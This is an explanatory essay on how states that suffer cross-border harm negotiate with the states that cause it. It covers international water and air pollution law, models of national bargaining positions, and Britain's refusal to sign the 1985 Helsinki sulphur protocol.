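# Source states and victim states in negotiations over cross-border harm, from acid rain to frontier AI

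## Source states, victim states and the law on cross-border harm

Cross-border harm, called transboundary harm in legal writing, is damage that begins in one country and affects people, property or the environment in another. For example, smoke from a factory a few miles upwind of a border may scorch crops on the other side. A filter would stop the damage, but the factory's owners would have to buy it, and the factory's jobs and tax revenue are all in the upwind country. The farmers' government has no power to inspect, fine or close the factory, so it has to ask the upwind government to act. Governments have had this argument over sulphur, salt, river water, refrigerant gases and toxic waste, and they now have it over the most capable AI models, which companies in a few countries develop and people in many others use.

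The source state is the country where the harm begins or whose companies cause it, and the victim state is the country that suffers it. Lawyers prefer "State of origin" and "State likely to be affected", the terms used in the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The International Law Commission, a body of jurists who draft and codify law for the United Nations, wrote the articles.

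Economists call the scorched crops an externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on others who did not agree to it. A one-way, or asymmetric, externality runs almost entirely from source to victim, as on a river where the upstream town never drinks what it discharges. In a mutual, or symmetric, externality, all the states concerned both cause the harm and suffer it, as with gases that thin the ozone layer. A state that shares in the damage has its own reason to accept a rule, while an upstream state usually needs some other reason.

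A country can be both a source and a victim of the same problem. Sweden campaigned against acid rain as a victim. Wetstone and Rosencranz reported in *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983) that between 70 and 80 per cent of the acid that fell on Sweden came from pollution emitted abroad. Yet two-thirds of Sweden's own sulphur dioxide came down in other countries, with the largest shares in the Soviet Union, Finland and Norway. Swedish officials valued cutting emissions at home partly because it gave them credibility when they asked other countries to cut theirs.

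### How treaties bind and what "blocking" means

A victim state that wants a firm commitment usually asks for a treaty. The 1906 agreement between the United States and Mexico over the Rio Grande, which rises in the United States and then forms part of the border, is a simple example of how a treaty takes effect. Mexican landowners had complained that American irrigators upstream were taking their water. Negotiators signed the treaty on 21 May 1906, which showed that the two governments agreed on the text. Neither government was obliged to deliver or give up anything before ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty's obligations. The US Senate gave its approval in June, the President ratified in December and Mexico ratified on 5 January 1907. The governments exchanged ratifications on 16 January, and the treaty entered into force the same day, according to the dates printed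 with *Distribution of Waters of Rio Grande* (1906).

Negotiations among many states have an extra step between bargaining and signing, in which the conference adopts a text. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, makes a two-thirds vote the default for this step. Many conferences choose consensus instead, so a text passes if no state formally objects. A treaty with many parties also typically enters into force only once a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require those states to account for a set share of the harmful activity, which gives large source states a say in whether the treaty enters into force.

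Throughout, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A conference can outvote a source state and adopt a text over its protest, and the source state will owe nothing under that text unless it later ratifies. So "blocking" a rule can mean four different things:

- Preventing adoption. Where the conference works by consensus, one determined state can do this alone. Where it votes, the state needs enough allies to deny the others two-thirds.
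- Weakening the text. The source state lets the treaty pass after its negotiators have taken out the numbers and deadlines, or written in exceptions that cover its own conduct.
- Staying outside the treaty. Other states adopt a strong text and ratify it, and the source state does not join. If the harm is one-way, such a treaty may bind everyone except the country whose conduct matters.
- Penalising states that legislate alone. A victim state can still pass laws for its own territory and market without anyone's permission. The source state has no vote on those laws, but it can make them expensive, for instance with tariffs or by withdrawing cooperation on some other subject.

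A victim state may find it harder to recover from a weak agreement than from a blocked one. If a source state prevents adoption in one forum, the other states can still sign an agreement among themselves. But a source state that has joined a weak agreement can point to its membership as proof that it has already acted.

The Rio Grande treaty shows how a source state can concede the substance of a demand without conceding the legal principle behind it. Under the *Convention between the United States and Mexico* (1906), the United States agreed to deliver 60,000 acre-feet of water a year, about 74 million cubic metres, and to pay the whole cost of storing and conveying it. In return, Mexico waived all claims for past and future losses along that stretch of the river. The United States also included a statement that it was conceding no legal basis for Mexico's claims and setting no general precedent.

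### From the Harmon doctrine to the no-harm rule

That last clause protected a legal position that the US government had taken eleven years earlier. In December 1895 Attorney General Judson Harmon advised the Secretary of State that international law did not make the United States liable for the water its citizens took from the Rio Grande. He reasoned that a nation's sovereign authority within its own territory is absolute and that only its own consent can limit it. He also wrote that accepting Mexico's claim would stop further settlement across large regions and force the country to abandon much of what settlers had already built.

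Legal writers turned this opinion into the Harmon doctrine, which holds that a state may do as it likes with the water on its territory, whatever happens downstream. Harmon's own argument was a little narrower. He accepted that a country may not dam a river so that it floods its neighbour, or turn the stream onto the neighbour's land, because either act would be a direct invasion. He considered taking water so that less of it reaches the neighbour only a remote injury. By that logic, smoke that crosses a border and burns crops looks more like a direct invasion than a remote injury.

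Scholars dispute how far any government has followed the doctrine. McCaffrey's *The Harmon Doctrine One Hundred Years Later* (1996) reviews American conduct during and after the Rio Grande dispute and concludes that the United States never applied the doctrine in practice. The 1906 deliveries support this conclusion, although the no-precedent clause suggests that the government delivered the water while keeping the option of invoking the doctrine later. Meshel's *The Harmon Doctrine is Dead, Long Live the Harmon Doctrine!* (2022) accepts that a rule of limited sovereignty now prevails, under which a state must use a shared river equitably and avoid significant harm to the other states that share it. She argues that states nevertheless keep pleading territorial sovereignty in court. Because she also counts downstream states that invoke their own sovereignty against a neighbour's use of the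 river, her cases are better evidence that states still argue from sovereignty than that they still believe in Harmon's rule.

An international tribunal heard a case about air pollution from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. The smelter's Canadian owner enlarged the works in the 1920s and built two stacks 409 feet high. The plant released about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 by 1930. The fumes moved down the Columbia River valley into the farms and forests of Washington State. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage and paid a number of farmers.

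The US government took the matter up with Canada in June 1927. The two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, their standing body for boundary questions, whose reports were not binding. In 1931 the commission proposed $350,000 for all damage up to the start of 1932. In 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing, and in 1935 the governments signed a convention. Under it, Canada would pay the $350,000 and a tribunal of three jurists would decide the remaining questions. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains both the convention and the tribunal's awards.

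The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, for the years 1932 to 1937. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than four per cent of the claim, all of it for damage to land and timber. It also put the smelter under temporary controls while scientists studied the winds in the valley. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal found no further damage since October 1937, imposed permanent controls and set out the rule for which the case is known. It held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, "when the case is of serious consequence" and the complaining state proves the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though a private company owned it.

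That holding had a weak legal basis. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on cases in which the US Supreme Court had judged disputes between American states, and Canada had not contested the general principle. The award bound only Canada and the United States. The principle reached a wider audience in 1972, when 114 nations met in Stockholm for a United Nations conference on the environment that Sweden and Norway had pressed for. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration includes both sides of the argument. Each state has a sovereign right to use its own resources, but it must also make sure that the activities it controls do no environmental damage in other countries or in places that belong to no state.

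The declaration was not a treaty, and no parliament ratified it. Wetstone and Rosencranz thought it the most important multilateral commitment of its kind but also called it vague. It gained legal force through custom, which is general practice that states accept as law and which can bind even a state that signed nothing. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, affirmed that the duty to prevent cross-border environmental damage had become part of international law. Under this duty, known as the no-harm rule, a state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant damage abroad.

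The fullest statement of the rule is in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. A source state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require official permission for hazardous activities and base its decision on an assessment of the possible damage abroad. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, a lower threshold than in the Trail arbitration. The articles cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. States likely to suffer the harm have a right to take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto the activity.

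The articles are also limited to harm that follows from the physical consequences of an activity, because the commission wanted to exclude the effects of one country's monetary or social policy on another. Whether they cover damage done by software across a network is an open question.

These articles are not a treaty either. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, as Pemmaraju (2023), the commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, puts it in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. As of July 2015, states had concluded no treaty based on them, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. A victim state can cite the articles as evidence of customary law, but a source state can reply that it never agreed to the details.

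### What a victim state has to prove

Lawyers call the duty of reasonable care "due diligence". It is a duty of conduct, so a source state that regulated sensibly has met it even if harm occurs. If the farmers downwind of the factory lose a harvest, their government has to show that the smoke ruined the crop, rather than drought or frost. It also has to show that the source state knew or should have known of the risk, and that its supervision fell below what one would expect of a good government with similar resources. Proof that the factory's owners were careless is not enough, because when a private firm runs the activity, the state's obligation is to set up suitable regulation and apply it.

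A source state cannot avoid responsibility simply by having weak laws. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. The standard also rises with the danger, and the International Law Commission expects more of a rich state with developed institutions than of a poor one. These points help a victim state, but they are matters of degree, so a source state with any regulation at all can still argue that it met the standard.

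At Trail the United States had a much easier task. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention, so the United States did not have to prove that Canadian regulators had been negligent. The convention let investigators enter the affected properties, and both governments had installed instruments to record sulphur dioxide in the valley. The tribunal still awarded only a small fraction of the claim. Experts for the two sides disagreed about what had killed the trees, and no one had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, so the tribunal had to reconstruct what had been standing. It found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock, and it ruled that the losses local businesses suffered because their customers had grown poorer were too indirect to compensate. It also refused to reimburse the US government for the cost of its investigations.

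All this concerned one smelter in one valley, whereas the acid that fell on Sweden came from at least nine countries. In a claim against any one of them, Sweden would have had to separate that country's sulphur from the rest.

A victim state with good evidence still needs a court or tribunal that can hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, in a treaty, by a standing declaration or by an agreement for the particular case. Arbitration also requires consent, and the Trail tribunal existed only because Canada had signed the convention that created it. The 2001 articles would not have changed this much. If the parties cannot settle a dispute, the articles let a victim state insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, but the source state need only "consider in good faith" the commission's findings and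 recommendations.

Source states sometimes accept blame without a judgment. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence. Canada's acceptance of arbitration is easier to understand given the tribunal's 1941 observation that both countries had an equal interest in fair compensation for proven damage and in the rejection of unproven claims, because an American company might one day injure Canadians. This happened in the acid-rain dispute of the late 1970s and 1980s. An upstream state on a river has no similar prospect of being harmed by the state downstream.

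## Two models of why source states resist and what changes their position

An upstream state that will never suffer in return may still accept a rule if complying costs little or if someone gives it an incentive to accept. Political scientists have built simple models of both possibilities. One predicts a state's position from how much it suffers from the harm and how much a remedy would cost it. The other represents the negotiation as a set of payoffs, which researchers use to work out what a victim state would have to offer or threaten.

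### The pusher–dragger grid

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, tried to explain why some governments press for strict environmental treaties while others resist them. They sorted countries into four positions by scoring each one high or low on ecological vulnerability and abatement cost. Ecological vulnerability is the damage a country suffers, or expects to suffer, from the pollution. Abatement cost is what it must spend to reduce its own emissions, expressed as a share of national income to allow comparison between large and small economies. A follow-up essay, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, also predicted how far each kind of state would comply with a treaty it had signed.

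| Position | Vulnerability | Abatement cost | Expected stance in negotiations | Expected compliance after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | High | Low | Demands strict rules | Full, or more than the treaty requires |
| Intermediate | High | High | Between pushers and draggers | Medium |
| Bystander | Low | Low | Between pushers and draggers | Medium |
| Dragger | Low | High | Resists | Low or none |

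For a one-way externality, the source state's place on the grid depends on the cost of abatement. The state hardly suffers from what it sends abroad, so its vulnerability is low almost by definition and it can only be a bystander or a dragger. In the example of the factory near the border, the upwind government is a bystander if the filter is cheap and a dragger if it is expensive.

"High" and "low" are relative to the other countries in the same negotiation. If all the countries have similar scores, the line between the boxes becomes arbitrary, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta acknowledge. A country can also change boxes, even if the pollution stays the same. Better technology may reduce its abatement cost, and new evidence may raise its estimate of the damage, as happened in West Germany in the early 1980s when people learned how badly acid rain had hurt their forests. So a victim state has some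 reason to fund research into the source state's own losses, although this will not help if those losses really are small.

The predictions about compliance matter to a victim state deciding whether a signature is worth having. A dragger may sign to extract money from other countries or gain a seat at the next round of talks, and then do little. A pusher may refuse to sign because it finds the text too weak, but still cut its emissions. Counting signatures could therefore be a poor way to tell which states are reducing the harm.

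### How well the grid predicts

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the grid on two sets of negotiations. One led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer. The other led to a 1985 European protocol that required its parties to cut sulphur emissions, or the flow of sulphur across their borders, by at least 30 per cent.

For ozone, they measured vulnerability by national skin cancer rates, because a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that can cause the disease. They knew that skin cancer has other causes, and they worked from what governments knew in the early 1980s, before it became clear that the layer thins most near the poles. The predictions largely held.

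The grid fit West Germany and the United States poorly. It classed West Germany as a dragger on ozone and the United States as an intermediate, yet both governments supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Falling costs may explain part of this. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that West Germany announced it would phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting gases, in 1995 and other such substances before the end of the century. By then its government had concluded that substitutes for the most harmful chemicals were close to commercially feasible for nearly all uses. They also found that countries whose firms hoped to sell the new technology favoured stricter rules. These explanations are plausible and fit the spirit of the theory, but they make it less useful for forecasting, because if a country can change boxes during the talks, a victim state can infer little about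 the outcome from that country's starting box.

The grid explained countries' positions on acid rain less well. It accounted for the pushers, but most other countries stayed passive through the 1980s and early 1990s, whether the grid had classed them as bystanders, intermediates or draggers. The data were also rougher. The paper estimated vulnerability from maps of how much acid each country's ecosystems could tolerate, and it used 1991 figures to explain a decision governments had made in 1985, an approach it describes as second-best. It left out the United States and Canada because the European monitoring network did not cover them adequately. On this evidence, the grid is better at identifying a victim state's allies than at distinguishing firm opponents from indifferent states.

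Rowlands (1995), in *Explaining national climate change policies*, applied the theory to 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated vulnerability from the expected effects of climate change on sea level and agriculture. He took abatement costs from three existing studies and filled the gaps with projections of each country's energy needs and its scope for switching fuels. He then predicted whether each government would promote an agreement, resist it or remain passive, and was right about 11 of the 24. Random guessing among the three answers would get eight right on average, and with so few cases, luck could account for the difference.

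A later test, Schuster's undergraduate thesis *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), had a similar result. The grid's predictions of countries' positions on the 2015 agreement were exactly right about a third of the time and roughly right about two-thirds of the time. Random guessing among the four boxes would be exactly right about a quarter of the time. Schuster also cites two earlier studies in which vulnerability to climate change poorly predicted a country's political commitment, and reports that scholars disagree on how to estimate the cost of cutting emissions.

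The theory has thus done best on ozone, where the researchers who developed it tested it, and much less well on climate change, where others applied it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only some industries made or used the ozone-depleting gases, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affects a country's whole energy supply. Nobody knows the cost of those cuts or the damage from climate change very precisely either, so a wrong prediction may mean that governments ignored their interests or that the researcher measured those interests badly.

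### The missing domestic politics

The grid treats a country as having one set of interests. But the people who pay for a filter and the people who breathe cleaner air are different, and a government may listen to one group more than the other. Several critics therefore wanted to add domestic politics to the theory.

Yasuko Kawashima's 1997 study of climate policy in five industrialised countries, which Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss at length, gives some support to both sides. She interviewed experts and classed the Netherlands and Germany as leaders, Britain and Japan as followers, and the United States as a laggard. As one would expect from the grid, interviewees in the other four countries were concerned about the ecological effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the high cost of cutting emissions. But she also found that individual political leaders in the Netherlands,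 Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost. Britain responded to pressure inside the European Union, and Japan wanted an active role in world affairs, neither of which the grid includes as a motive.

Sprinz had already found evidence of domestic influences in his doctoral research on acid rain, *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (1992). He interviewed experts in nine European countries in 1990 and 1991 and asked them to rate the influence of the public, environmental groups, green parties, polluting industries and the firms that made pollution-control equipment. He subtracted the polluters' influence from the equipment makers', and the difference separated the countries that had signed the 1985 sulphur protocol from those that had not, without error. Officials told him how this worked in Germany and Sweden. Strict domestic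 laws had created a market for equipment that removes pollutants from exhaust gases. The manufacturers became exporters, which made their governments more willing to sign agreements that would oblige other countries to buy the same equipment.

A perfect fit among nine countries is weak evidence, and Sprinz advised caution about the sulphur results. The interviews also took place five years or more after governments had decided on the protocol. Communist rule in Hungary and Czechoslovakia had ended in the meantime, so he thought their high scores for public pressure might reflect the time of the interviews better than the 1980s. Another result, which bears more directly on the grid, is that countries more vulnerable to acid rain had only slightly stronger environmental movements and green parties. Concern about any one of nine environmental problems, from tropical forests to toxic chemicals,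 was a much better predictor of their strength, perhaps because campaigners who gain strength on one issue can use it on another. If so, a source state may respond to a victim's complaint because its own citizens are already organised around a different issue.

In their reply to critics, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that other researchers could connect the grid to a fuller model of domestic politics. They defend the simple version as a first estimate of where countries will stand, and ask anyone who adds a variable to show that it explains substantially more. They also reject the suggestion that abatement cost alone can explain countries' positions, arguing that without vulnerability it is hard to see why any country would accept an expensive remedy.

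The demand for simplicity is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection for someone who wants to change a source state's position and so needs to know which ministry, industry or voters stand in the way. Even successful negotiations may not be enough. Harrison and Sundstrom's *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* (2007) points out that negotiators go home to domestic politics when the meetings end. Its example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty under which industrialised countries agreed to reduce their collective emissions by 5 per cent. The United States, which produced about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases, took part in the negotiations but withdrew in 2001.

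### Reciprocity, rewards and sanctions

The grid leaves little for a victim state to do except wait for costs to fall or for evidence of damage to mount. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, start from the victim's side and ask how it can make restraint pay for the source. Call the source state's cost of acting C. In their model the victim has three ways to outweigh it:

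- Reciprocity. The victim offers to restrain its own harmful conduct if the source does the same. The source gains a benefit B from the other side's restraint, so the offer works only if B is greater than C.
- Reward. The victim offers money or a concession on another subject, worth R to the source. R must be greater than C.
- Sanction. The victim threatens a penalty that would cost the source S. S must be greater than C, and the source must believe the threat.

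Reciprocity suits mutual externalities. If two countries' factories both send smoke across the border, each can make its own cuts conditional on the other's, and the agreement can deal with smoke alone. In a one-way externality B is zero or close to it, because the victim does the source no harm that it could offer to stop. Mitchell and Keilbach mention the treatment of political dissidents as an extreme case. No government threatens to punish its own dissidents until another country stops doing the same, because the threat would obviously have no effect.

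A victim of one-way harm therefore has to bring in something from outside the problem, a tactic called issue linkage. The model predicts that the type of linkage will depend on the balance of power. Weak victims will pay, since they cannot impose a penalty larger than C. Strong victims may threaten or pay. They have an incentive to try threats first, because a successful threat may cost nothing, while a successful promise has to be paid for. But if a threat fails, the victim must either carry out the penalty, which usually hurts its own economy too, or lose credibility.

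Mitchell and Keilbach illustrate the predictions with three international regimes. On the Rhine, downstream countries helped pay for reductions in French salt, and under the ozone treaty richer countries paid into a fund for poorer ones. The third regime is whaling, where the problem changed over time. At first the members of the International Whaling Commission, which dates from a 1946 convention, were mainly concerned that they were depleting a stock they all hunted. They tried to deal with this mutual externality through quotas. Norway and the Netherlands withdrew in 1959 because they considered the quotas too strict, and other states used their right to opt out of particular limits. Some quotas ended up binding only countries that did not hunt the species.

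Later, governments with no whaling industry began to object to whaling itself. They had no whaling of their own to give up in exchange for others' restraint. The United States, the most powerful of them, relied on threats of sanctions. Mitchell and Keilbach observe that the United States might yet decide that paying whalers to stop would work better, "however morally repugnant" that seemed. Strength alone therefore does not settle the choice between threats and payments, because a strong victim may refuse to pay on principle even when payment would be effective.

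These three cases show that the model can describe real bargaining, but they are a weak test of it. They were chosen as illustrations, and in all three, states had created an institution, so they cannot show how often a victim of one-way harm gets nothing. The model is also meant to explain which kind of agreement states design, so a case can fit it even if the agreement did little to reduce the harm.

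### A worked example with one victim

Suppose a source state would have to spend 10 to stop a discharge that causes 25 of damage in one downstream country, and that the source gains nothing from any restraint by the victim. Then C = 10 and B = 0, so reciprocity fails because B is less than C.

Stopping the discharge would still leave the two countries better off by a total of 15, since it would cost the source 10 and spare the victim 25 of damage. Both gain if the victim pays the source more than 10 but less than 25. At a payment of 15, for example, the source gains 5 and the victim gains 10.

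The model does not predict where in this range the payment will fall, and each side has a reason to mislead the other. The source wants the victim to believe that the work costs 20. The victim wants to appear to suffer losses of only 12, which is hard to claim credibly if its ministers have spent years publicising losses of 25 to get the source's attention.

If the victim could impose a penalty of 12 by restricting trade, the source would rather spend 10 than lose 12, so a credible threat would stop the discharge without any payment. The combined gain is still 15, but the source ends up 10 worse off and the victim 25 better off. This outcome is closer to what the no-harm rule requires where it applies, because the source bears the cost of controlling its own pollution. If the victim's strongest penalty would cost the source only 6, the threat alone would fail. It may still help when combined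 with a payment of 5 for agreeing, because the source would then be 11 better off agreeing than refusing, before counting the 10 it must spend.

The analysis so far depends on treating 10 and 25 as facts about whole countries. Mitchell and Keilbach, like Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, take states' interests as given, and neither model shows how a government arrives at its figures. The source state's 10 may be the net of a cost of 30 to one mining region and a benefit of 20 to everyone else. If a payment of 15 went to the national treasury rather than to the miners, they might remain as opposed as before, and the government might refuse an offer that seems to be in the country's interest.

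### Many small victims

The bargain becomes much harder if the same damage is split among several countries. Suppose five victims each lose 5. The total damage is still 25 and the source's cost is still 10, so stopping the discharge is as worthwhile as before. But no victim would pay more than 5, so none could buy the source's agreement alone.

The five victims could pay together. If the source accepts 12, each victim contributes 2.4, avoids 5 of damage and gains 2.6. But clean water reaches all five whether or not they pay. If one refuses, the other four can still cover the 12 by paying 3 each, and they gain 2 each, while the country that refused gains the full 5. If two refuse, the remaining three pay 4 each and gain 1. If three refuse, the last two would have to pay 6 each to avoid losses of 5, and the deal collapses. So each victim would like to be one of the two that can safely stay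 out, but if three try it, all five keep suffering the damage.

Sanctions have the same problem. A country that restricts trade with the source bears the cost of its own restrictions but shares the cleaner water with the four others. Each country therefore has a reason to let the others make the threats, and the source can refuse in the hope that too few will join.

The victims can reduce the temptation by signing an agreement that takes effect only when all five have ratified. Each would then lose its gain of 2.6 by staying out. This works only if the other four would walk away without the fifth. They would still gain 2 each by going ahead, so the fifth has some reason to expect them to drop the condition. The incentive to hold out would be weaker if the source insisted on 20. Each of the five would pay 4 and gain 1, while four countries acting without the fifth would have to pay 5 each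 and gain nothing. By demanding more, the source state can therefore make it easier for the victims to stay together, though they gain much less.

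## Britain and the Scandinavian demand for sulphur cuts, 1972–1994

In the early 1970s Norway and Sweden began campaigning for other countries to emit less sulphur. They most needed to persuade Britain, which emitted more sulphur dioxide than any other country in Western Europe. The wind carried much of it across the North Sea, and little blew the other way. On the pusher–dragger grid Britain would count as a dragger, with low vulnerability and a high abatement cost. Norway and Sweden had little to bargain with and relied on evidence, persuasion and their own example rather than payments or sanctions. British governments turned them down until 1986, then accepted limits in European Community law in 1988 and deeper cuts in 1994.

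### Sweden's claim and the sulphur budgets

Long before governments discussed the problem, scientists suspected that British pollution was reaching Scandinavia. Menz and Seip trace the idea to 1881, when Brøgger established that pollution was travelling from the United Kingdom to Norway. In 1959 Dannevig suggested that acid was killing fish in Norwegian waters. The argument became better known in 1967 and 1968, when the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén blamed sulphur from Britain and central Europe for the acidification of Scandinavian lakes and rivers. He could draw on decades of rain and air measurements from a monitoring network that began in Sweden in the 1940s.

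Sweden made its case to other governments at the 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm, where it presented a national study of the effects of airborne sulphur on its environment. Many people doubted the study at first, but Wetstone and Rosencranz report that later research confirmed its conclusions. That year Norway began an eight-year research programme, which cost $16 million and involved more than 150 scientists. By the early 1980s, 18,000 of Sweden's 85,000 lakes had become acidic, and more than half the lakes in Norway's four southernmost counties had lost their fish. The granite under both countries does little to neutralise acid, so rain did far more damage there than in the Ruhr, even though it was no more acidic.

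No one could tell from the state of the lakes which countries' sulphur had fallen in them. In the 1970s an OECD study traced sulphur across borders, and a European monitoring network later made regular estimates of how much each country sent and received. *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus, 1991) reprints the network's figures for the early 1980s, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

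| Country | Emitted | Carried abroad | Deposited at home | Arrived from abroad | Total deposition | Share from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 150 | 102 | 48 | 590 | 638 | 92% |
| Sweden | 550 | 348 | 202 | 968 | 1,170 | 83% |
| West Germany | 3,630 | 2,338 | 1,292 | 1,452 | 2,744 | 53% |
| Britain | 5,340 | 3,750 | 1,590 | 428 | 2,018 | 21% |

Norway could do almost nothing about its acid rain alone. Its environment ministry calculated that cutting Norwegian emissions by a quarter would raise the pH of its rain by at most 0.02, and Norwegian industrialists dismissed strict domestic limits as expensive "tokenism". European countries polluted one another, but the pollution between Britain and Norway went almost entirely to Norway. Britain sent nearly nine times as much sulphur abroad as it received.

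### The 1979 convention

The Scandinavian governments took their demand to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members included the Soviet bloc, the United States and Canada. They wanted a treaty with fixed cuts, or at least a promise that emissions would not rise. Britain and West Germany led the opposition to both. As a result, the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, signed in Geneva in November 1979, set no numerical limits on emissions. It set up joint monitoring and research, and required members to notify and consult one another about policy changes likely to significantly affect the flow of sulphur across borders. It was a framework convention, a treaty of general duties to which members could later add protocols with specific obligations.

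Britain supported the convention reluctantly. According to Wetstone and Rosencranz, it agreed to it because it expected new nuclear power stations to reduce its sulphur emissions anyway, so it could comply without changing its energy or pollution policies.

British officials then used the weak treaty as an argument against a stronger one. The state electricity board told a parliamentary inquiry that the convention called for more research before any control policy, and that faster action would go against its terms. Giles Shaw, a junior environment minister, told a second Stockholm conference in 1982 that acid rain was a "grave" problem, but that future joint action must depend on the conclusions reached once work under the convention was complete.

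The convention still helped the Scandinavians, because it gave them regular meetings where they could make proposals, and shared data to support those proposals. At the June 1983 meeting, Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that all members cut their sulphur dioxide emissions to 30 per cent below 1980 levels by 1993. The other members responded coolly, and the Norwegian delegation pledged that Norway would make the cut whatever the others did.

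### West Germany's forests

In 1979 West Germany seemed as unlikely as Britain to change its position. It burned a lot of coal and had few lakes that acid could damage, so its officials thought the Scandinavian problem hardly affected them. Then the needles at the tops of German firs and spruces began to turn yellow and drop. In the autumn of 1982 a committee of forty forestry experts reported damage to 560,000 hectares, or 7.8 per cent of the country's forest. A year later a government report put the share at 35 per cent.

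Bernhard Ulrich, a scientist at Göttingen University, argued that acid was washing nutrients such as calcium out of the soil and releasing aluminium that could poison trees. Scientists abroad had neither fully accepted this theory nor disproved it. The German government acted anyway because it feared the damage might become irreversible while it waited for proof. Helmut Schmidt's cabinet ordered new rules for large power plants in September 1982, and Helmut Kohl's government kept them after it took office. The upper house of parliament, which represents the German states, extended the rules to about fifty more plants. Officials expected the regulations, enacted in July 1983, to cut national emissions by a third within ten years.

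German ministers had much the same uncertain science as British ministers, and their country was similarly dependent on coal. But they could see trees dying in their own country, and the Green Party was gaining votes. Abatement was still expensive. A 1990 appraisal that Ramus cites put the cost of the rules at 50 billion Deutschmarks. West Germany is therefore good evidence that a source state changes its position when it discovers that it is also a victim.

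The cost also gave German companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. In June 1982 West Germany had already asked the European Community to act on air pollution. Its change of side gave Norway and Sweden, which were not members, a powerful ally within the Community.

### The 30 per cent club and the Helsinki Protocol

In March 1984 Canada and nine European countries met in Ottawa and promised to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993. The Europeans were West Germany, France, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. People soon called the ten countries the "30 per cent club", and Time's *A treaty to curb acid rain* reported that they hoped to put pressure on other governments, mainly the United States. The Canadian environment minister, Charles Caccia, said polluters could not "continue to dump on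 us the garbage" from their own property.

The club made resistance more embarrassing, but it gave a country like Britain no material reason to join. Its members had promised to cut their emissions whether or not others did, so Britain would receive less of their sulphur even if it stayed out. A threat to withhold the cuts would have been hard to believe, since Norway, Sweden and West Germany wanted them to protect their own lakes and forests.

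The following year the club's promise became a treaty. UNECE's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985), known as the Helsinki Protocol, required its parties to cut sulphur by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. They could apply the cut either to their total emissions or only to the sulphur that crossed their borders, so a country could comply even if its total emissions fell by less than 30 per cent. The protocol needed sixteen ratifications and entered into force on 2 September 1987.

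Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, lists twenty-one countries that signed the protocol, including the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Ottawa group. Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not sign. The preamble acknowledged that some countries outside the protocol would still "contribute significantly" to reducing the pollution. The protocol lacked the country that mattered most to Norway, because Britain contributed more to the acid falling on Norway than Norway did itself.

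### Why Britain refused to sign

In a written answer on 4 July 1985, four days before the protocol opened for signature, the environment minister William Waldegrave gave two reasons why Britain would not sign it (Hansard, 1985). He said that the protocol took no account of the reductions Britain had made before 1980, and that it would be wrong to commit the country to the investment needed to guarantee a 30 per cent cut by 1993. The government aimed instead to make the same cut by the end of the 1990s, which would bring emissions 47 per cent below their 1970 peak.

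The protocol measured its 30 per cent cut from 1980, which required a much larger reduction from Britain than a 1970 baseline would have. Wetstone and Rosencranz report that British emissions fell by 24 per cent between 1970 and 1980. If the 1970 level is 100, Britain was at 76 in 1980, and the protocol would have required it to reach about 53. A 30 per cent cut from the 1970 level would have required only 70, about 8 per cent below the 1980 level.

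Britain deserved less credit for the earlier fall in its emissions than this suggests. Wetstone and Rosencranz attribute the fall mainly to an economic downturn, which reduced coal and oil use, and to the growth of nuclear power. Works in Progress' *The end of acid rain* (2023) also attributes it mostly to the downturn rather than to deliberate policy. Sweden had meanwhile cut its emissions from about 900,000 tonnes in 1970 to 500,000, largely by requiring low-sulphur fuel, and Norway had cut its emissions by 30 per cent over a decade. Both countries could have made Waldegrave's complaint with at least as much justice, but they accepted the 1980 baseline. They did, however, have much more to gain from a treaty.

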